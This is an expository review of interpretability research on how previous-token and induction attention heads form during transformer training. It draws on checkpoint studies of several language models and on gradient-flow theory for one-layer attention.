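# Previous-token attention in transformer training: why it forms early and how it shapes what is learned next

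## Previous-token heads, induction heads and the terms needed to follow their training

A previous-token head is a transformer component that attends mainly to the token immediately before the current one and copies information about it into the current position. It matters largely because an induction head in a later layer uses that information to continue patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, the two heads together raise the probability of B when A appears again. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out this induction circuit in small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that such circuits may provide most of language models' ability to learn from their context, though they call their evidence preliminary and indirect.

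These heads arise from training on next-token prediction, often early, and are not designed by hand. Researchers have tried to explain why attention settles on the previous token and how the resulting pattern affects what the model learns afterwards.

### Logits, the residual stream and attention

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it predicts the next token. It first computes a list of logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Training changes the model's weights by gradient descent, a long series of small steps that reduce a loss. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual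 next token.

Inside the model, each position has a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the embedding of the token at that position (a vector that stands for the token), and in many designs a second vector that encodes the position adds to it. Every layer reads the stream and adds its own output back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

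$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial embedding, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits.

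Because the contributions add up, one can trace each of them separately to the output. The shortest path skips every layer and runs from the token's embedding straight to the unembedding. It carries information about only the current token, so it can at best approximate bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows another. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" often following "Barack".

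An attention head works in two stages. It first computes a query vector $q_t = W_Q x_t$ at the current position $t$ and a key vector $k_s = W_K x_s$ at every position $s$ up to and including $t$, where $x_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and a softmax over positions turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one:

$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r)}$$

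(Standard implementations also divide the scores by the square root of the head's dimension.) The head then uses these weights to average the streams, multiplies the average by two more matrices, $W_V$ and then $W_O$, and adds the result, $W_O W_V \sum_s a_{t,s} x_s$, to the stream at position $t$.

The key-query weights, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine where a head attends. The value-output weights, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what it writes, and so which logits it raises. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which they run a model that has only attention layers, record its attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. Training, however, changes both sets of weights at once, which raises the question of which develops first.

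The key-query weights can pick out a position by several attention routes: a fixed distance back, the first token of the text, or a token whose content matches the query. A previous-token head uses a fixed distance, or lag, of one. If each position $t$ has its own vector $p_t$, and these vectors are perpendicular and of unit length, the matrix

$$W_K^\top W_Q = \lambda \sum_t p_{t-1}\, p_t^\top$$

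gives a score of $\lambda$ to the preceding position and zero to every other, whatever the tokens are. Elhage and colleagues note that with sinusoidal position vectors a shift by a fixed distance amounts to a rotation, so one matrix can again serve all positions.

A softmax never gives a position exactly zero weight. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, point out that for attention to fall entirely on chosen positions, the gap between their scores and the rest would have to grow without limit. A finite gap can come close. With 100 positions to attend to and equal scores at all but the preceding one, a gap of 5 puts about 60 percent of the attention on that position, and a gap of 10 puts more than 99 percent there. At random initialization the scores are nearly equal and attention is nearly uniform, so training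 has to create the gap.

### The induction circuit on the sequence A B C A

In a text consisting of a start marker followed by the tokens A, B, C and A, the rule "what followed A before will follow it again" gives B as the prediction at the last A.

A previous-token head in the first layer attends one step back from each position, so at the position of B it attends to A. Its value-output weights convert the embedding of A into a different vector, which records that A came just before, and add it to the stream. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes this conversion as a remapping. In a space of many dimensions, even a random matrix sends the embedding of A to a vector almost perpendicular to the original, so the stream can hold both "the token here is B" and "the token before was A" without mixing them up.

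| Position | Token | Preceding token, as recorded by the first layer | Match with the query at position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | start marker | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | A | C | no |

In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, A. Its key-query weights give a high score to any position where the first layer has recorded A as the preceding token. Here that is only position 2, so the head attends to it. The head's value-output weights then read the token at that position, B, and raise B's logit.

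Elhage and colleagues identify the shifted key as the central trick, meaning that the key at position 2 depends on the token at position 1. They call this K-composition because the output of an earlier head enters the keys of a later one. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads they examined attend to the start marker and add almost nothing. A position that draws attention in this way, regardless of its content, is called an attention sink.

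The circuit follows a rule rather than a stored table of word pairs, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing on random tokens, where language statistics don't help. They show the model a random sequence twice and look for heads that make the correct continuation more likely the second time. How far the rule generalizes depends on the training data. When Bietti and colleagues trained a model on text in which only a few fixed characters called for copying, the induction head was active only for those characters. When the characters were chosen at random, it responded to any repetition.

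Trained models also don't match the diagram exactly. The first-layer head that Elhage and colleagues found attended mainly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the current token and the one two positions back. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports two previous-token heads, a head that attends to the current token and two induction heads in one small model.

### Why the standard circuit needs two layers

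In the first layer, the key at position 2 is computed only from the token B and its position, so it doesn't yet record that A came before. A query for A can match position 1, which holds A, but the value there encodes A, and the model must predict B.

One-layer models copy in a cruder way. Elhage and colleagues describe the heads in these models as tables of skip-trigrams, each consisting of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token whose probability the pair changes. In one such model, 10 of 12 heads appeared to copy heavily, raising the probability of tokens already seen wherever training statistics made those tokens plausible successors. The tables contain characteristic errors because one set of weights pairs the current token with the earlier one, and a separate set pairs the earlier token with the next one. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must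 also promote "keep … in bay".

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this limitation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Their task requires the model to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision solves the task for sequences of length $n$, then $hmp = \Omega(n)$, so this product must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension and precision that grows only logarithmically with $n$.

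In the proof, Alice holds a string of $k$ bits and Bob holds an index, and Bob must learn the bit at that index from a single message from Alice. Alice does not know the index, so her message must have at least $k$ bits. Their data can be interleaved in one sequence, with one of Bob's tokens before each of Alice's bits. Bob's token is a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before every other bit, and the sequence ends with another question mark. A model that solves the induction task outputs the wanted bit at that last position. In a single layer, each key and value depends on only one token, so the sums inside the softmax split into a part that Alice can compute and a part that Bob can compute. Alice can send her part in a number of bits proportional to $hmp$, so $hmp$ must be at least proportional to $k$ for a one-layer model to solve the task. The argument does not extend to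 two layers, because the keys at Alice's positions in the second layer can depend on Bob's tokens.

The theorem concerns size and does not rule out one-layer models altogether. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) notes that bounds of this type involve a tradeoff among heads, dimension and precision, and do not establish that a given number of heads fails at every width. Training results also favor two layers over one. Bietti and colleagues generated sequences from the character statistics of Shakespeare, but chose certain characters as triggers and, within each sequence, always followed a given trigger with the same randomly drawn character. After a trigger's first appearance, a two-layer model predicted its successor with over 99 percent accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences and 95 percent when they varied. A one-layer model reached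 about 55 percent.

Olsson and colleagues tested what the second layer contributes by altering the attention computation so that each key already contained information from the preceding token, a change they call a smeared key. According to Barez and colleagues, one-layer models with this change develop in-context learning, which they otherwise never do. The standard design therefore needs a second layer because a previous-token head must first add the preceding token's information to the keys.

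### Which token is the "previous" one

In this literature, "previous token" can mean either the token before the target or the token before the current position. A model at position $t$ predicts the token at $t+1$, so the token before the target is the one at $t$. That token needs no attention head to reach the output, because the residual stream carries it there. A previous-token head at position $t$ attends to the token at $t-1$, two places before the target. In the sequence A B C A, when the model predicts the fifth token, the token before the target is the last A, and the previous-token head attends to C.

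Papers that measure distance from the target, the token being predicted, can thus seem to be about previous-token heads when they are not. Yüksel and colleagues train a one-layer model on sequences in which each token depends on several earlier ones. They count back from the target, so distance 1 is the attending position itself and distance 2 is the lag of 1 that defines a previous-token head. In their trained model, attention from a position to itself differed in strength from attention to the other relevant positions. They attribute the difference to the skip connection, which already carries the current token past the attention layer.

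The distinction matters most for Markov chains, which theoretical work often uses as training data. In a first-order chain, the next token depends only on the current one, at the attending position. If the transition probabilities are the same in every sequence, the token at $t-1$ adds nothing to the prediction. A previous-token head can still help in the in-context version of the task, where each sequence has its own transition probabilities and the model must infer them from the pairs of consecutive tokens it has seen so far.

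A previous-token head could lower the loss in two ways. It can help directly when the next token depends on the last two tokens. For example, many words can follow "well", but after "as well" another "as" becomes much more likely. It can also help indirectly by providing input to an induction head, in which case the copied information need not affect any logit until a later layer uses it.

One-layer models offer some evidence that the direct use can be enough for previous-token heads to form. These models contain no induction circuit, but Elhage and colleagues found that they tend to develop a few heads that attend by position. The example shown attends to either the present or the previous token. In deeper models, we can't tell which use a head serves from its attention pattern alone, because both uses require attending to the previous token. The value-output weights are more informative.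 For direct use, they must produce content-dependent output, a change in the logits that varies with the attended token, whereas an induction head needs only a record of that token's identity in a form its keys can match.

Researchers have studied the early appearance of these heads by measuring attention in language models at successive points in training, analysing gradient descent mathematically in simplified transformers, and running controlled experiments in which they fix or supply part of the circuit or alter the data. The results conflict on whether the previous-token head forms before the rest of the circuit, along with it or after it. Bietti and colleagues describe a top-down order, in which the model learns useful outputs while attention is still spread evenly, and the heads learn where to attend only later. In the one-layer setting of Yüksel and colleagues, each attention pattern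 develops together with the weights that turn the copied tokens into predictions. Olsson and colleagues observed a bump in the training loss while induction heads form. The bump shows when the full circuit starts working, but on its own it can't show when the previous-token head formed.

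## When previous-token heads appear in the training of language models

Researchers date a head by saving copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints, and scoring every head in each copy. The previous-token score measures how much attention a head pays to the position just before the current one. For a text of $n$ tokens, its simplest form is the average of the attention weights from each position $t$ to position $t-1$:

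$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} a_{t,t-1}$$

The induction score, which Olsson and colleagues call the prefix-matching score, uses a sequence of $m$ random tokens shown twice. A token at position $t$ in the second copy also stood at position $t-m$, and the token that followed it there is at $t-m+1$. The score is the average attention to that following token:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{2m} a_{t,t-m+1}$$

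Both scores range from 0 to 1 and measure only attention, so a head can score highly before its value-output weights write anything a later layer can use. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) tracks induction heads across the checkpoints of two models with about 7 billion parameters each, and reports a causal copying score as well as attention-based scores.

### The abrupt change that raised the question

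Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the difference between the loss at the 50th token of a text and the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, from below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed. The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose in the same window. For the large models, the window came 1 to 2 percent of the way through training.

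The models' predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads had formed. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay. Small models that Olsson and colleagues trained on a different dataset changed in the same way.

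These measurements, like the bump in the loss, do not show when the previous-token heads form. The large models also have only 15 time points each, and the results for each model come from a single training run.

### A two-layer model followed through five stages

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed the two kinds of head separately in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a model with two attention layers, no feed-forward networks and about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each layer has eight heads. The label 0:1 means head 1 in layer 0, counting both from zero.

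They divided training into stages with the local learning coefficient, a measure of how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds that of the current setting by less than $\epsilon$. The coefficient is

$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}$$

so halving the permitted increase in loss shrinks the volume by a factor of about $2^\lambda$. A low coefficient means that many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. Strictly, the definition applies only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in mid-training has not reached, but Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout. They placed a stage boundary wherever the curve of estimates flattened. This procedure takes no account of attention patterns, so it had no built-in tendency to separate previous-token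 heads from induction heads.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in predictions | Change in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions approach bigram statistics | None reported |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three and four tokens become easier to predict | Some first-layer heads begin to attend more to the previous token |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | None reported | Previous-token scores of 0:1 and 0:4 rise |
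| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | In-context learning improves | Previous-token scores of 0:1 and 0:4 rise further; induction scores of 1:6 and 1:7 rise |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | No significant change found |

In this model, previous-token scores start rising before step 6,500, and induction scores only after step 8,500. The previous-token scores are still rising in LM4, so the two processes overlap. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, an online summary of the work, describes the first part of the circuit as starting to form in LM3 and the whole circuit as complete in LM4.

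The weights suggest that the layers begin to connect earlier. During LM2, the heads that later make up the circuit already begin to compose, meaning that the second-layer heads read from the part of the residual stream that the first-layer heads write to. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit form before its effects can be measured in outputs or attention patterns. The order in the attention scores therefore doesn't show that one head finished forming before the next began.

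Changes during LM2 also suggest why a previous-token head would form before any induction head can use it. The model starts to depend on position during this stage, as setting its position vectors to zero begins to raise the loss. It also gets better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens, for which the token at $t-1$ is directly useful. Hoogland and colleagues say only that previous-token heads may be involved.

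*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) provides firmer evidence from the same kind of model. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with its average, then sorted the 1,000 predictions that worsened most according to the kind of pattern each involved. At step 8,500, the previous-token heads helped predict simple common sequences. By step 50,000 they had taken on other roles, and Wang and colleagues associate them at that stage with induction patterns. In this model, direct use of the previous token seems to have come before its use in the induction circuit.

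Heads of the same type were not interchangeable. Of the two previous-token heads, 0:1 mattered most for proper nouns and 0:4 for dates and runs of spaces. Wang and colleagues also removed each of the two induction heads in turn and tracked how in-context learning developed with only the other in place. Head 1:7 developed several thousand steps before 1:6, which later specialized in patterns common in computer code. That gap is at least as long as the whole of LM3, so the delay between previous-token and induction heads depends considerably on which induction head is measured.

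Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and found stages LM1 to LM4 in the learning coefficient each time. This is more direct evidence for the division into stages than for when individual heads form. They do not claim that other architectures or datasets would produce the same sequence.

### Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

Public checkpoints let researchers look for the same order in larger models. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B has 128 heads and was trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. OLMo 1B has 256 heads and was trained on about 3 trillion tokens. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward networks. It also has 256 heads and was trained on about 5 trillion tokens. According to Xu, the training data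 for both OLMo and OLMoE was DCLM, a collection of web text.

The checkpoints, ten for Pythia and eight for OLMoE, are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. At each one, Xu gave the model 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contained a random pair A B among filler tokens and ended in a second A. Xu then computed a selectivity ratio for every head, dividing the attention from the last A to a target position by a baseline for the other positions. The target is B for induction, the position before the last A for a previous-token head, and the first token for an attention sink.

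| Milestone, in training tokens | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint examined | 2 million | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 3 heads with an induction ratio of 50 | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 30 heads with a previous-token ratio of 30 | 6 billion | 117 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 10% of heads are attention sinks | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
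| At least 50% of heads are attention sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

OLMo reaches its induction milestone 94 billion tokens before its previous-token milestone, the reverse of the order in the two-layer model, but the two milestones require different numbers of heads. The induction milestone requires three and the previous-token milestone requires thirty, though a single previous-token head can supply an induction circuit. When Xu instead followed the strongest head of each type, both types passed their thresholds within the first 2.1 percent of training in every model, which for OLMo means by the 52-billion-token checkpoint. The previous-token milestone, at 117 billion tokens, marks when previous-token attention had become common among OLMo's heads and gives little indication of when the first such head appeared.

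In OLMoE, both milestones fall on the first checkpoint, so the checkpoints can't show whether one came before the other. Even the induction dates for OLMo are uncertain. Xu says that the first induction heads appear at about 10 billion tokens, but also reports that one of the three final induction heads had already been identified at 2 billion, the earliest checkpoint available.

Pythia's record starts almost at random initialization, but the main series jumps from step 512 (1.1 billion tokens) to step 3,000 (6.3 billion), and both milestones fall in that gap. A separate measurement narrows the gap for induction. At step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2.1 billion tokens, the most selective head already had an induction ratio of 125. When Xu replaced the true target with random positions, 99 percent of the ratios were below 1.5. At least one strong induction pattern therefore existed by step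 1,000. The head that is strongest at the end of training had a ratio of only 3.9 at step 512. Xu gives no corresponding figure for previous-token heads at step 1,000, so the order of the two milestones remains unknown.

#### Attention sinks come later in two of the three models

Attention sinks form on a different timetable. In OLMo, no heads counted as sinks at 52 billion tokens, 7 percent did at 117 billion, and 70 percent did at 264 billion. The share rose more gradually in OLMoE, from 3.5 percent at 20 billion tokens to 42 percent at 104 billion and 76 percent at the end of training. In both models, induction heads were present well before sinks made up more than half of the heads. The order is less clear in Pythia, where the first induction heads and the first sinks appeared at the same checkpoint in the main series, though sinks made up only 11 percent of heads then and 58 percent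 at the end of training.

None of the three models had an attention sink in its first two layers at any checkpoint. For OLMo and OLMoE, these results make it unlikely that previous-token attention has to displace widespread attention to the first token to form. Attention to the first token mostly spreads later and in other layers.

Xu also found that the set of heads that carry out induction changes during training. Of all the heads that were either among the first to pass the induction threshold or among the final induction heads, only about a third were in both groups. Previous-token heads were steadier in Pythia and OLMo, where only a few dropped out, but less so in OLMoE. A study that selects heads at the end of training and traces them backwards can therefore miss early heads that later lost their function. Hoogland and colleagues chose which heads' scores to report partly by the heads'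 eventual place in the circuit.

### Before, together, or too close to tell

In the two-layer model, previous-token attention starts to grow first, but previous-token and induction heads then develop side by side. For the billion-parameter models, the available checkpoints are too far apart to show which came first. None of the three gives convincing evidence that induction heads came first, since the only apparent case rests on the unequal counts for OLMo.

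The problem with checkpoints is hard to avoid in public models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that induction heads form between 64 million and 3 billion tokens. It puts the earliest OLMo checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, compared with 2 billion for the version that Xu used, and considers Pythia the only public family with early enough checkpoints. Its own experiments use new models with 30 checkpoints in the first billion tokens. It also finds that batch size and context size predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Previous-token scores measured at similar intervals would show the order in which previous-token and induction heads form much more clearly than the public checkpoints can.

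Closer spacing would not remove the effect of thresholds. To admit a head to a circuit, Xu requires a ratio of 50 for induction but 100 for previous-token attention. If the baseline is the average over the other 255 positions, a ratio $r$ corresponds to a share of attention

$$p = \frac{r}{r+255}$$

which is 16 percent for a ratio of 50 and 28 percent for a ratio of 100. Two heads whose attention grew at exactly the same rate would thus cross at different times, and the induction head would appear to form first. The ratio of 30 in the milestone for previous-token heads corresponds to only about 11 percent, far less than one would expect of a head that attends mainly to the previous token.

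The structure of the induction circuit has the opposite effect on the measured order. A previous-token head that gives a share $a$ of its attention to the preceding token writes that token's identity into the residual stream with a strength proportional to $a$. If the induction head's key-query weights would produce a score gap of $\mu$ at $a = 1$, the actual gap is about $a\mu$. A gap of 5 therefore requires $\mu = 50$ when $a = 0.1$, but less than 6 when $a = 0.9$. Even if training began strengthening both heads at the same moment, the induction score would tend to rise later than the previous-token score, because it depends on both heads.

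A head can also change considerably before its score does. In Pythia's strongest induction head, Xu measured the participation ratio, roughly the number of independent directions over which a head's outputs spread across different inputs. The ratio rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, while the head still attended less to the induction target than to an average position. A head may therefore cross a score threshold late in its development.

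Even a precise measurement of the order in which the heads form would not establish a cause. The previous-token heads in the two-layer model may have formed because they helped to predict common sequences, and the induction heads may then have used them. Both may also depend on some other change. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the abrupt window could be when a model first learns to pass information between layers, which would enable induction heads and other multi-layer mechanisms together. Testing such explanations requires intervention, as in their smeared-key experiment, which gave the keys direct access to the preceding token and made the rise in in-context learning occur earlier.

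Some induction heads may not need a previous-token head. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head attends to a previous copy of the current token and copies the position of that previous copy, and the induction head then attends to the next token after it. Xu found a head in OLMoE that attends to earlier copies of the current token and never to the induction target. Removing it lowered accuracy on the induction task by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for randomly chosen heads in the same layer. The standard circuit has no such head, so the order in which its two parts form may not apply to every induction head in a large model.

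## Theory with one attention layer: why attention concentrates on one earlier position

Checkpoints show when attention changes, but to explain why, we have to start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention scores. For a model with one attention layer, this gradient is simple enough to write out in full. Such a model has no later layer to use a copied token, so attention to an earlier position can grow only if the token there directly improves the prediction.

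### The gradient on an attention score

Consider one head at one attending position. Let $z_j$ be the score it gives to position $j$, $s_j$ the resulting attention weight, and $V = W_O W_V$ its combined value-output weights. If the head attended only to position $j$, it would write $v_j = V x_j$. With its attention spread out, it writes the average $o = \sum_j s_j v_j$. The benefit of position $j$ is the rate at which the loss $L$ falls as a little of $v_j$ enters the output:

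$$b_j = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial o} \cdot v_j$$

Attention weights sum to one, so a higher score for position $j$ takes attention from every other position. In derivatives, $\partial s_j / \partial z_j = s_j(1 - s_j)$, and $\partial s_i / \partial z_j = -s_i s_j$ for any other position $i$. The chain rule then gives the direction in which gradient descent moves the score:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = s_j \Big( b_j - \sum_i s_i b_i \Big)$$

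The sum on the right is the attention-weighted average benefit. A position's score rises only if what it would write lowers the loss by more than this average, so a useful position's score can still fall when another position is more useful. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) point out in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* that this resembles the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a type spreads through a population when its fitness exceeds the population's average.

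If the value-output weights are zero, every $v_j$ and every benefit is zero, so no score changes for any data. The value-output weights can still change, because their gradient depends on the attention-weighted average of the tokens, which is available even when attention is uniform. They therefore change first, learning from an average over all positions. Once they carry some signal, the benefits differ between positions and attention begins to shift. The average then becomes less uniform, which speeds up learning in the value-output weights.

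Real models start from small random weights. A random $V$ gives each position some benefit on any single example, but these benefits nearly cancel when averaged over the data, because a random matrix in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the useful one. Standard attention adds a further delay because the gradient on $W_Q$ contains $W_K$ as a factor, and the gradient on $W_K$ contains $W_Q$, so the scores grow slowly while both are small.

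### Several informative positions in competition

Yüksel and colleagues ask what happens when several positions are informative to different degrees. For the mathematics they use a regression task with $T$ positions, of which $h$ matter, and a model with $h$ heads. With the positions numbered by importance, not by distance, the model must predict

$$y^\star = \sum_{k=1}^{h} m_k V_k^\star x_k + \text{noise}$$

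Here $m_k$ is the signal strength of position $k$, with $m_1 > m_2 > \dots > m_h > 0$, and $V_k^\star$ is a matrix of norm one that describes what the token at that position contributes. The analysis assumes that tokens at different positions are uncorrelated and that the matrices $V_k^\star$ are perpendicular to one another (the entrywise products of any two sum to zero). Each head has a free score for every position, so where it attends depends only on position.

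Let $G$ be the list of matrices that the model should apply, one per position: $m_k V_k^\star$ at each informative position and zero elsewhere. Let $P$ be the corresponding list for what the heads currently apply, so that head $k$, with value-output weights $V_k$ and attention $s_k$, adds $s_{k,j} V_k$ at position $j$. The loss is then half the squared distance between $G$ and $P$, plus a constant for the noise. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights and the attention obey

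$$\dot V_k = (G - P)\, s_k, \qquad \dot s_k = \Pi(s_k)^2\, V_k^\top (G - P), \qquad \Pi(s) = \mathrm{diag}(s) - s s^\top$$

where a dot means the rate of change over time. The difference $G - P$ is what the model still has to learn at each position. The first equation moves a head's value-output weights toward the average of this remainder, weighted by the head's attention. In the second, $V_k^\top (G - P)$ compares the head's weights with the remainder at each position, which gives the benefits $b_j$. The matrix $\Pi(s)$ subtracts the weighted average and multiplies by $s_j$, as in the gradient above. It appears twice because the gradient passes through the softmax to reach the scores, and the softmax then turns the change in scores into a change in attention.

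### An example with four positions

Suppose there is one head and four positions, with signal strengths 2, 1, 0 and 0. The head begins with uniform attention, a quarter on each position, and with $V = 0$. The first equation gives

$$\dot V = \tfrac14 \left( 2 V_1^\star + V_2^\star \right)$$

so the first value update contains the two signals in the ratio 2:1. After a short time $t$, $V$ is about $t/4$ times $2V_1^\star + V_2^\star$. The benefit of the first position is the overlap of this matrix with $2V_1^\star$, which is $4t/4$, and the benefit of the second is its overlap with $V_2^\star$, which is $t/4$. The raw force on attention is therefore in the ratio 4:1. Signal strength counts twice, once in how much the value-output weights have learned about a position and once in how much that knowledge lowers the loss.

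| Position | Signal strength | Raw force | Force after subtracting the mean of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |

In the short context, the second position at first loses attention, even though it is informative, because its benefit is below average. With the same two signals among eight positions, the mean benefit falls to 0.625, so the second position gains attention from the start, though nine times more slowly than the first. In both cases, the first position gains more attention than the second.

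The expansion that Yüksel and colleagues give for early training shows how far attention lags behind the value-output weights:

$$s_j(t) \approx \frac1T + \frac{t^2}{2T^3} \Big( m_j^2 - \frac1T \sum_i m_i^2 \Big)$$

$V$ changes in proportion to time, whereas attention changes with the square of time. In the example, by $t = 1$ the coefficient of $V_1^\star$ has grown from 0 to about 0.44, on its way to 2, while attention to the first position has risen only from 0.25 to about 0.27.

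### Heads converge on the strongest position and then separate

The first theorem of Yüksel and colleagues describes where this process ends when all heads start out identical. If the heads' value-output weights and attention initially favor the first position at least as much as any other, the flow converges to

$$V = \frac{m_1}{h} V_1^\star, \qquad s_1 = 1$$

Every head attends only to the strongest position and supplies an equal share of its signal. In the proof, early leads in $V$ and in attention strengthen each other, so the first position never loses its lead. The loss cannot rise under gradient flow, and only one resting point is compatible with that ranking. Two identical heads on the four-position task would thus each end with $V = V_1^\star$ and ignore the second position. The loss, excluding noise, would fall from 2.5 to 0.5 and stay there.

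Heads in a real model are never exactly identical. A second theorem bounds their difference after time $t$ by $\epsilon e^{ct}$, for some constant $c$, if they initially differ by at most $\epsilon$. The bound holds until a time proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Heads that start with small differences therefore stay together long enough to come close to the shared solution.

Leaving that solution is slow because $\Pi(s)$ is zero when all attention is on one position. A head that keeps a small share $\epsilon$ of its attention on the second position can still leave the solution. Its value-output weights learn $V_2^\star$ at a rate proportional to $\epsilon$, while its attention moves at a rate proportional to only $\epsilon^3$, so the value-output weights again change first. During the transition, the head also wrongly applies $V_2^\star$ to the token at the first position. The other heads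 cancel the error by learning a negative amount of $V_2^\star$, and their correction fades as the head's attention moves away from the first position.

Yüksel and colleagues prove that the departing head ends with $V = m_2 V_2^\star$ and all of its attention on the second position. They assume that the other heads adjust instantly and that the departing head does not return to the first position. These assumptions make the result weaker than the one for the shared phase, although simulations of the full equations closely follow the simplified equations.

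#### Three heads and twelve past positions

The experiments use a transformer with a single block and three heads, trained to predict the next token. The vocabulary has 50 tokens, and each token in a sequence comes from the distribution

$$x_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}\Big( \sum_{k=1}^{3} A_k \sum_{i \in I(k)} \alpha_i\, x_{t-i} \Big)$$

The sets $I(1)$, $I(2)$ and $I(3)$ divide the twelve preceding positions into three blocks of four, starting with the nearest, and every position in a block has weight $\alpha_i = 1/4$. The matrices $A_k$ turn the average token of each block into logits. Their scales are 28.9, 17 and 10, so each block affects the logits 1.7 times as strongly as the next one.

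At initialization, attention was uniform. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the nearest block, with some attention left on the middle one. At step 300, one head had moved to the middle block while the other two stayed on the nearest. By step 1,000, each head attended to a different block.

To test what the model could predict at each stage, Yüksel and colleagues trained other transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. They compared predictions using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The full model's predictions first approached those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token and finally the 12-token. To match the 4-token model's predictions, the full model had to learn what to write as well as where to attend.

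These results are not specific to the previous token. The nearest block covers the attending position and the three tokens before it (lags 0 to 3) with equal weight. A simplified version of the model, without skip connections or a feed-forward network, used blocks of two, so its nearest block covered lags 0 and 1. When the weights within each block were 0.7 and 0.3 instead of equal, heads attended more to the position with the larger weight. This agrees with the regression theory, where the same expansion for a block gives each position a raw force proportional to $m_k^2 \alpha_i$.

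#### What changes the number and order of stages

The stages depend on how much the blocks differ in importance. When each block mattered 1.5 times as much as the next, three distinct stages appeared, but at a ratio of 1.3 the stages overlapped. When the blocks were equally important, the simplified model learned one block first and then the other two together. Random differences in initialization determined which block came first.

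Initialization mostly affected how fast the model learned. In these runs the value-output weights began at zero, and smaller initial attention weights slowed learning. When the attention weights also began at exactly zero, all heads remained identical and the model never got past the first block, as the theory predicts.

With fewer training sequences, the model completed fewer stages. When trained on 600 sequences instead of the 9,000 used in the main experiments, it concentrated on the two most important blocks and gave little weight to the third, even after it had begun to fit noise. When data are scarce, a weakly predictive position may therefore never get its own head, while the strongest position is the last to be affected.

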